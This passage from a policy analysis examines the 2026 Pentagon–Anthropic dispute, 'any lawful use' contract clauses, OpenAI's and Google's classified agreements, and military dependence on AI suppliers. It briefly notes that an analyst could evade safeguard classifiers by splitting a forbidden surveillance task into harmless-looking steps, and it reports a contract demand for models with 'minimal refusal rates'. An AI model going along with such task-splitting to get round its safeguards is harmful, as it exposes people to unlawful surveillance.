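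The Pentagon does want some limits on models, however. The same strategy rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and makes "model objectivity" another main buying criterion. Somebody in the Pentagon has to decide what counts as ideological, which means Hegseth wants to choose the limits himself. That is easier to defend than wanting no limits, but it also means claiming more power over the product.

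Officials also expect suppliers to restrict how other customers use their models. In June, Michael described models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as a kind of cyber weapon. He said their makers must be "careful and thoughtful about what they're doing" (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). So the Pentagon accepts that a company should judge which uses of its model are too dangerous, but only for other users.

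### How a supplier can change what a commander can do

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how a supplier's ordinary business decisions can narrow a military's options, even when the supplier is not hostile. The paper is a conceptual argument for a design it proposes and reports no experiments, but the ways it describes this happening are plausible.

A military headquarters might use a model to sort drone video and reports and suggest which sites analysts should examine first. If the supplier tightens its usage policy, a model installed on a classified network will work as before, because the supplier cannot access it. But the headquarters may breach the terms if it keeps using the model, so its lawyers have to work out whether a given task is still allowed, and cautious staff will drop the task. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers,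 it can also block the task directly.

Suppose the supplier then trains a new version. It may refuse requests that the old one answered, or rank the sites differently, without anyone intending either change. Officers who had learned where the old version makes mistakes must now learn where the new one does. They may not notice the change at first, because a changed ranking looks like a correct one.

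If the supplier withdraws altogether, the headquarters needs another model or has to go back to sorting by hand, which its analysts may no longer do well. This possibility gives the supplier bargaining power long before any withdrawal. Wei and Shu add that, over time, staff come to ask only the questions a dominant model answers readily.

Contracts and technical design can reduce each of these risks, though some of the risk remains:

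| What the supplier does | Useful contract term | Useful technical design | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens its usage policy | Terms fixed for the life of the contract | Rules on permitted tasks kept in the ministry's own software | Negotiation over the next contract |
| Replaces the model | A right to keep the old version and to go back to it | The ministry's own tests, repeated on every version before the switch | The old version falls behind rivals |
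| Withdraws | Notice, and a licence to keep running the installed version | A second model behind the same interface, and a rehearsed manual method | Abilities that no other supplier offers |

In the January strategy, Hegseth told programme managers to buy modular systems, documented well enough for an outside firm to connect a new part "without prime contractor support". Wei and Shu would go further and limit models to producing analysis. State-owned software would choose the model for each task, record what happened and hold any action until a person authorises it.

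NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It also covers the capability to "prevent use of" a system. That could mean a technical switch, which Anthropic did not have, or it could include a contract term that forbids certain uses. The difference matters to suppliers because Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

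A ministry can also acquire enough rights to do without the supplier. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes an August 2025 guide for Pentagon contracting officers on securing the right to modify AI systems "with or without" the contractor's help. This works better for ordinary software than for frontier models, which few organisations have the computers or expertise to retrain. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and keep, remove most of the risk that a supplier will withdraw access, but they are usually less capable than the best closed models.

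Speed and stability remain in tension. The government argued in court that Anthropic might hide its own judgments in future versions of Claude. If that is the danger, taking every new version within 30 days increases it, because the military receives more versions and has less time to examine each. A ministry can use a well-tested old model or a barely tested new one, and the strategy clearly favours the new one.

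The removal of Claude suggests that one frontier model can replace another for sorting and summarising intelligence, though Mythos was harder to replace. The targeting software kept running as the war with Iran went on. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both. He had led the quarrel with Anthropic, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence of their quality. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the removal because it relies on no single language model for any part of its work.

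### Disagreements inside the US government

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, was using an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon was telling judges that Anthropic's products endangered national security. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament", according to the Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

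The NSA got only part of what it wanted. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 June that some of the agency's offices had been cut off. By August the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis, while the Pentagon still barred Claude from intelligence analysis and code writing. NSPM-11 lets agencies keep working for up to a year with a company they would otherwise have to drop, for instance for testing or for sharing intelligence about threats. The White House named no company, but the exception closely fits the NSA's case.

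Civilian officials were also more welcoming than Hegseth. Amodei met senior White House staff on 17 April for talks about Mythos that Anthropic called "productive and constructive", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. According to press reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. But when a Times reporter asked Michael in May whether Anthropic could ever regain the department's favour, he replied, "not at the Department of War".

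The Air Force had more trouble carrying out the ban than defending it. Hegseth's original six-month period would have ended in late August. The Pentagon's chief information officer set a deadline of 2 September and then, in a second memo dated 2 April, moved it to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos nearly identical, except that the second omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Judge Lin had suspended one of the two designations a week earlier, which probably explains the change.

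On 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report it by 1 August and remove it by 1 September. In mid-July, the Air Force sent a similar letter to many of the largest defence contractors, warning that they could lose all their Pentagon business. Within a month, the Air Force told them to "stand by", writing that "you are not required to remove from your inventory Anthropic products or services". It warned that the guidance might change again depending on the lawsuits. A Pentagon official said the pause was temporary and the department-wide ban was absolute.

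Some of the confusion arose because software firms build on one another's services, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude. The government caused the rest. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, reported that different offices of the same agency were asking contractors to certify different things by different dates. One form was so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors, often with a reminder that making false statements to the government is a crime.

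The military's lawyers were in a weaker position to object than the NSA. They advise commanders on whether a strike or a new weapon is legal, so an "any lawful use" clause makes their advice more important. In February 2025, Hegseth had removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks. Their successors know why those lawyers were removed, though they may still be entirely independent.

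Serving commanders rarely criticise a secretary in public, so most open military dissent comes from people who have retired. In March, former Army, Navy and Air Force leaders and Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a letter calling the use of the supply chain risk designation against an American firm over contract limits a "category error", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). After the appeals court upheld the exclusion, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Retired officers are not responsible for the next operation, so their letters are an imperfect guide to what serving commanders think.

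### What other countries' ministries want

Most governments depend on foreign companies for frontier AI, and so also on the governments that regulate those companies. In June 2026, for example, US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company suspended both (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*), and Indian developers lost access overnight (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The US government lifted the order two weeks later without a public explanation. A ministry that had built its planning around either model would have had nobody to negotiate with, since the supplier had not made the decision.

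Britain accepts some of this dependence and tries to manage it. The government's 2021 Integrated Review of security policy sorts technologies into those the country should own, those it should develop with allies and those it can buy access to. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir, an American firm, on AI for military decisions and targeting, and Palantir promised to invest up to £1.5 billion in Britain. The partnership gives British officers software similar to their closest ally's, but it also exposes them to American politics. The ministry's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As in the Pentagon's directive, the amount of involvement required depends on the circumstances.

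France puts more weight on a domestic supplier. Its armed forces ministry set up its own AI agency in 2024 and announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026. The software will run on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry gives up some choice in return, since Mistral has fewer resources than the largest American laboratories. In 2021, the ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set the limits and can take back control.

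European law would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI used only for military or national security purposes. As Constantin points out, a European company that refused to allow a military use of its AI would have to rely on its contract.

Ukraine is buying technology for a war it is already fighting. In 2023 its government set up Brave1, which gives grants to defence technology firms and connects them with military units that can test products at the front and quickly report faults. Most of these products are drones and other narrow systems. This approach avoids reliance on one large contractor, but it does not give Ukraine a domestic substitute for a frontier model.

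China has tried to avoid the problem by tying its industry to the state. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI calls for "military-civil fusion", in which civilian research and companies also serve the armed forces. A law passed that year obliges organisations to support intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would find it very hard to publicly refuse a military customer. Beijing's stated position on control resembles Western ones. It told the UN in a 2021 paper that weapons using AI should stay under human control, but outsiders have few ways to check what that requires of Chinese units.

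All of these governments promise some human involvement, but their wording is loose enough to cover very different weapons. They differ more over supply. France accepts a smaller choice of models to stay independent of foreign suppliers, while Britain accepts dependence on them to get better tools. Chinese suppliers have little ability to refuse their government. Unusually, the Pentagon has several frontier developers under US jurisdiction, so it could drop one and still have others to use.

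### Should elected governments set the limits?

Officials defend the "any lawful use" clause on democratic grounds. In the post announcing the designation, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary, and a court martial can try an officer, whereas a company's managers answer mainly to its investors. If every supplier set its own limits on use, a lawful operation might be possible with one model and forbidden with another, and the rules might change whenever a supplier got new owners.

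The argument is even stronger outside the United States, because a British or Indian minister bound by an American company's red lines would be following rules made by people their country's voters did not choose.

Hegseth also compared Anthropic to Raytheon, telling Amodei that Raytheon does not dictate how the military may use its missiles. But a missile has one purpose, and the military tests it for years before firing it in a war. Manufacturers also specify the temperatures and loads a weapon can stand, and armies respect those limits because the maker knows the product best. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run autonomous weapons was largely a similar warning about its product's limits. Its ban on mass surveillance was less so, because it objected mainly to the state of the law, on which a software developer has no special authority.

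The democratic argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hegseth drew. It is a good reason to stop a company from deciding during an operation whether it may continue, but a weaker reason to forbid conditions that both sides know before they sign, because a government that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. An elected government's right to choose its suppliers does not by itself oblige a company to sell. Congress can create such an obligation, and has done so for some emergencies in the Defense Production Act.

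Critics of the clause also argue that "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is old, secret or disputed. Much of American surveillance law dates from the 1970s, when following thousands of people took thousands of hours of work. The amount of work required protected people from surveillance that the law did not prohibit. A model that can combine purchased location data, public posts and official records, each of which may be legal to hold, removes most of that work.

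The NSA's collection of telephone records shows how secrecy weakens a limit of "any lawful use". From 2006 the agency collected records of Americans' calls in bulk under orders from a court that sits in secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it. The government would have told a supplier bound to "any lawful use" in those years that the programme was legal, and the supplier could not have checked. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, so outsiders cannot know all the rules that now apply to military AI.

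In other cases the facts are public but the law is contested. The administration described the capture of Maduro, in which Claude was reportedly used, as law enforcement, but many international lawyers considered it a breach of the UN Charter. Under the clause, the government's own reading of the law prevails in practice, at least until a court rules otherwise.

The executive can also rewrite many of the limits itself. With NSPM-11, Trump cancelled a Biden administration memorandum and its guidance, which listed forbidden uses of AI. He also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but that does little to address concerns about lawful surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a rights group,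 accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

Defenders of the clause can answer that judges, inspectors and Congress do correct illegal programmes, and that officers must refuse clearly unlawful orders. But in the telephone case the correction took nine years and began with a leak. A better answer is that restrictions set by a company are a weak alternative. Anthropic could not enforce its exceptions, and it lost its place to competitors once it insisted on them. A company can also drop its restrictions as easily as it announced them. Anthropic's refusal usefully drew public attention to the gap in surveillance law but did not close it.

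The case for democratic control is therefore a case for legislation. The clause came from a secretary's memo, and Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from data it can legally buy. For now, a supplier that imposes a stricter rule is mostly disagreeing with the department that wants to use the product, though it would be opposing a democratic decision if Congress had settled the question.

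## What do AI companies want from defence work?

OpenAI and Google say they share Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but both accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. xAI had already accepted it. All four companies wanted the Pentagon as a customer. Some of their reasons are much better documented than others.

### Why developers want the work

AI companies want revenue from defence work, though the sums have so far been modest. In the two years after ChatGPT's release, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth roughly $670 million to nearly 323 companies, an average of about $2 million each, according to an analysis by Fortune (2024). The agreements of July 2025 were far larger, but even $200 million is much less than the several billion dollars that Anthropic feared losing in 2026 because of the government's measures.

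AI developers are probably interested in defence work because of the market it could become. In late 2024, military work with generative AI consisted mostly of small projects and tests, but the business could become huge if the technology turns into a basic part of computing (Fortune, 2024). For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes, who considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. The study predates the Pentagon's offer of $200 million for a frontier model.

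Developers' contracts and announcements are evidence that they want influence. The July 2025 agreements gave all four a role in advising on the Pentagon's AI strategy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company also expects to join a Pentagon working group of frontier developers, cloud providers and officials. Meta has a broader aim. Its chief global affairs officer argued in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) that wide use of open models such as Llama would help American and allied values shape the standards other countries adopt. Wide use of Llama would also help Meta's software become the standard.

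Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the developers give little evidence for their risk forecasts, which focus on an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She considers this self-serving. A ministry that believes in such an arms race has a reason to buy quickly.

It is harder to tell how far the companies believe in national defence. OpenAI wrote that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" as its adversaries adopt the technology, but a company that only wanted the money would say the same. Conduct is better evidence than public statements. Anthropic had a model on classified networks before any of its rivals, which fits with a belief in national defence, but being first also had commercial value.

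Concerns about recruitment mostly discourage AI companies from taking military contracts. Executives at OpenAI and Google may have feared a staff revolt like the one over Project Maven, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). There is little sign that any frontier developer took defence work to attract engineers.

A company can harm its reputation by accepting defence work or by refusing it. After OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work, users boycotted ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in the App Store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and within three days announced new limits on surveillance. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) attributes the change to the public backlash rather than legal review. But Anthropic had also unsettled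 some of its customers by refusing the Pentagon.

Fear of retaliation certainly put pressure on the companies, but it may not have decided the matter. A source acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight with Anthropic helped set the tone for talks with the other three developers. Google signed two months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, and it can argue, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that rejecting the clause would have carried serious legal and business risks. But Google was already negotiating before the designation. Threats probably made little difference to xAI, which had agreed even earlier and whose founder, Elon Musk, has derided rivals' approach to safety as "woke".

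### How the earlier bans loosened

The companies dropped their general bans on military use in 2024 and early 2025, and agreed to broad terms for classified work a year or more later. OpenAI removed its blanket ban in 2024 and later signed a contract with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, TechRadar reported. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception to its own ban for US agencies and their contractors, according to Deccan Herald. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Palantir and Amazon the same month. Meta and Anthropic both relied on contractors to deal with security and procurement rules, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. In February 2025, Google deleted its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

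By February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards for use on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. They gave up little by doing so, because staff there mostly want help with documents and slides. Allowing use on classified networks was a harder decision, because the military runs operations on them. xAI signed first, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI followed within days and Google in late April.

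| Company | Earlier rule | Dates of change | Terms for defence work | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restrictions on many uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | November 2024: offers Claude through Palantir. 2025–26 talks: gives up most restrictions. 26 February 2026: refuses "any lawful use" | The two bans remain, and the Pentagon no longer uses Claude | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change an installed copy |
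| OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" uses | 2024: drops the ban. 27 February 2026: agrees to classified use. 2 March 2026: adds limits on surveillance | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing law | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Google | 2018 pledge against AI for weapons and some surveillance | February 2025: deletes the pledge. Late April 2026: agrees to classified use | "Any lawful government purpose", with two uses it "should not" serve | Google, which must adjust them if the government asks |
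| xAI | No known ban | July 2025: prototype agreement. February 2026: agrees to classified use | "All lawful use", with no announced exceptions | Not public |
| Meta | Ban on military use of Llama | 4 November 2024: exception for the US, soon extended to four close allies. September 2025: five more countries, NATO and EU institutions | Governments are responsible for lawful and ethical use | Whoever runs the downloaded model |

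The companies differ more in which projects they choose than in how their contracts are worded. Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI offered only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones, integrate weapons or select targets. Among the frontier developers, only xAI bid for the drone software itself. The Pentagon seems to have tolerated these refusals, though they reflect some of the same concerns as Anthropic's red line. When a company declines to bid, the military can still ask another one, whereas a ban in a contract restricts the military for as long as it uses the product.

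### Contractual bans, legal promises and technical safeguards

Suppose an analyst wants a model to build profiles of thousands of Americans by combining purchased location data with browsing records. Government agencies may lawfully buy such data, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026).

Anthropic wanted a contractual ban, which forbids work even though the law allows it. If the military did the work anyway, it would be in breach, and the supplier could object or withdraw if it found out. However, under ordinary federal contracts, a company usually has to keep working during a dispute, and any remedy is mostly money, paid months or years later.

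A promise to obey existing law permits the profiles, because making them is legal. The promise still has some value. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a company generally cannot sue the government for violating a stranger's constitutional rights, but can claim breach of contract if the contract requires the government to respect those rights. However, the promise has the same weakness as the "any lawful use" clause, because the government interprets the law.

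A technical safeguard can block the analyst's request immediately, without a lawsuit or even agreement on the law. Developers train models to refuse some tasks, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block forbidden requests. However, classifiers make mistakes, and an analyst could divide the job into steps that each look harmless. The safeguard also lasts only as long as the supplier has the right to keep it on.

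Google's contract gives it little protection on any of these points. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes terms under which the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that prevented a lawful use.

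Google told Axios that it remained committed to a "public and private sector consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). That commitment depends almost entirely on the Pentagon's goodwill.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI negotiated its classified agreement in a few days and published extracts on 28 February, the day after signing. It added two clauses on 2 March. Most of the contract is still secret, so the published clauses may mean less or more than they appear to.

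The general permission lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It also mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which the extracts do not define.

Under the contract, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This excludes less than it seems to because, as Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* observed, only Pentagon policy regulates autonomous weapons specifically, and that policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each target. The contract also requires rigorous testing before the Pentagon uses AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which suggests that the model could be part of one. A similar limit covers other "high-stakes decisions", but only where existing rules require a person's approval.

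OpenAI's main answer to concerns about weapons is that it supplies its model only through the cloud, and not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. One Google researcher told Nolan that today's large models are in any case too big and slow to run on a drone. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to drones by radio, so the cloud condition is a weaker barrier than OpenAI suggests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic thought the condition made no difference, because such uses would run in the cloud anyway.

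For intelligence work, OpenAI's contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches), two surveillance and security statutes, and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, replies that these legal authorities have rarely prevented large-scale surveillance. Several programmes that gathered data on millions of people relied on the same executive order. Another clause permits domestic policing only within the limits of the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, and other laws.

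The March additions are stronger. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information bought from companies. Since the law allows the government to buy and analyse such data, OpenAI obtained a restriction that goes beyond the law, at least on paper.

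Critics focused on the definitions. Laperruque gave the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one user in a hundred was American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, but the military could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them. The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds.

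Brad Carson, a former congressman and under secretary of the Army, welcomed the clause but imagined how a hostile government lawyer would evade it. In remarks that thezvi reproduced, he suggested that a single search, such as asking who in Tulsa had visited a mosque and booked a trip to New York, might not count as "tracking". The explicit reference to the "use" of purchased data makes such arguments harder, though not impossible.

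The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Laperruque called this a meaningful restriction but wanted to know what would happen in a joint task force, or if an intelligence agency asked another office to run a search for it.

OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later change. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it probably does not. The contract cites Directive 3000.09 with the date of its 2023 version, which gives OpenAI's reading some support. In June, Trump ordered an update of the directive. If the new version is looser, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about which one applies.

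OpenAI enforces the terms mostly through what it calls its safety stack, the trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring around the model. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over these, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the government. It can also terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but that would come too late to prevent a misuse and may not be possible. According to Tillipman, the Washington Post reported that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had withdrawn it before a replacement was ready.

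Tillipman thought the safety stack might be the most meaningful protection in the deal, but asked which term would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's January strategy called for models free of usage constraints that limit lawful military applications, which suggests the Pentagon would want the lawful use to prevail. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". On that view, the safeguards depend on OpenAI's models staying ahead of its competitors'.

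It is puzzling that the Pentagon agreed to any of this. According to thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, it was willing to compromise with Anthropic on other wording but insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. If so, it conceded to OpenAI on 2 March roughly what it had refused Anthropic three days earlier. Personal trust may have played a part. Tillipman's more persuasive explanation is that OpenAI defined its limits by reference to laws that the government interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce its own limits.

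### What the released contracts contain

The papers The Intercept published in September 2026 cover the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Under them, Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and hold seminars on "responsible AI". A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to help military staff install and use the system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, which run US operations in each region.

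OpenAI had presented these engineers mainly as a safeguard, and they may well notice misuse that nobody at headquarters would see. But they are also there to make the product work for the customer, and an engineer attached to a command during a war is poorly placed to object. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no equivalent of the blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's amendment, though The Intercept was still waiting for those two companies' classified agreements.

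One OpenAI document caused a separate argument. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of the contract, numbered P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A sheet both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted that version.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not include it. The Pentagon also described the document as a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

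OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon asked for the wording, but whether OpenAI accepted it is unresolved. The request has an innocent explanation, since soldiers have legitimate questions about explosives and hacking that a civilian model might refuse to answer. But as a contract term, it would undermine the safety stack that OpenAI's red lines depend on. In September, Vincent described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, so somebody is already deciding what such a model should refuse.

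Evans said that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines, and that the signed agreement reflects these restrictions. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which gives it an interest in the company's reputation, but the documents came from the government.

### Integrators, weapons makers and cloud providers

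Palantir and Anduril depend on defence far more than the frontier developers do. Both companies grew in a market with few large suppliers. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the "Last Supper" of autumn 1993, when the Pentagon invited about two dozen executives of leading contractors to dinner. Officials warned them that budgets would shrink, and a wave of mergers followed. The newer firms sold themselves as a faster alternative to the large contractors that remained.

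Palantir wants a choice of models for its platform. A developer's usage policy is a risk to Palantir because customers blame the platform when a feature disappears. Palantir also gains bargaining power if models are easy to swap. Its role makes red lines harder to enforce, since the developer's limits may be in a private agreement with Palantir and not in any government contract.

Anduril makes weapons, so a strict ban on autonomy would affect its main business. It has worked with OpenAI and is developing wearable devices with Meta for soldiers. Scale AI adapts other companies' models. Fortune (2024) reported that it was retraining Meta's open model Llama for national security tasks such as planning operations. Meta was one of Scale AI's investors at the time. An open model suits this kind of business because the contractor can change it without asking the developer each time.

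These firms do not always want what the Pentagon wants. Hegseth asked for parts the military can replace, while a supplier earns more from a system only it can maintain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to monitor proprietary military AI.

Cloud providers earn money whichever model the military prefers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle joined the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that they had accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. NVIDIA also joined, and so did Reflection, which DW described as a start-up that makes open models. NVIDIA's chips run the software in some fully autonomous drones, according to a New York Times report cited by The Intercept.

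Hegseth's threatened ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic was a greater danger to Amazon than the loss of Claude from military networks. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and also sells to the Pentagon, so the ban could have forced it to choose between the two.

### Investors and trade associations

Investors generally want access to the defence market without political risk to the companies they own. Some supported Anthropic in court, but 1789 Capital, a venture firm whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., reportedly withdrew from a planned investment in the company. The firm's close ties to the president make it unrepresentative of investors in general, but its withdrawal suggests that a developer's political reputation can affect its funding as well as its sales.

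Trade associations can object to government policy without exposing any one member to retaliation. This may be why the industry's criticism of the September appeals ruling came from the CCIA, whose members include Amazon and Google, rather than from Anthropic's competitors. The association argued that the judges had turned a law against malicious foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. Because the majority did not require bad intent, the CCIA fears that a company could be labelled a supply chain risk for setting an ordinary, openly stated licence condition.

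The CCIA represents suppliers, so it favours their freedom to set terms, but its concern extends beyond frontier AI. When agencies buy commercial software under the usual federal rules, they start from the supplier's standard terms, and contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. Washington Technology's article adds that companies too frightened to negotiate will also stop warning the government about terms that are bad for both sides.

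AI companies with no interest in defence may soon face the choice the Pentagon gave Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause requiring AI suppliers to allow use of their systems for "any lawful" government purpose. According to Tillipman, the draft would also prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses because of the supplier's policies.

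## What do AI company employees and safety researchers object to?

Several Google employees resigned in 2026 over the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, but their objections differed. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, did not want to work for a company that was going to help kill people, as Biddle reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, would have accepted some military uses, such as missile defence, but objected in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the contract set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

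Critics of these contracts tend to merge three objections: that the work is wrong, that the models are not reliable enough for it, and that secrecy and competition are weakening the standards for judging reliability. Each objection calls for a different remedy. A more reliable model would address worries about mistakes, but not Liguori's objection to what the model is for.

### The objection to the work itself

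Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Her doubts began when she learned about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon agreement became public in April, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and urged her colleagues to "stay human".

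Some DeepMind employees feel deceived more than they oppose defence work in general. According to Turner, Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Employees who don't object to arms manufacturers can still object to learning that they work for one. "There was a pride in doing AI for good for a very long time," one DeepMind researcher told Nolan.

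Others in the industry think refusing defence work would be a mistake. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, signed the 2018 pledge but now argues that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four senior technologists as part-time officers, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta.

Older surveys also suggest that many AI professionals do not share the protesters' objections. When Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report, only about a quarter felt negative about working on Pentagon-funded projects. A 2021 survey of machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found strong opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to other military uses, especially logistics. Both surveys predate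 ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what staff at frontier developers think now.

### Why researchers doubt the models' reliability

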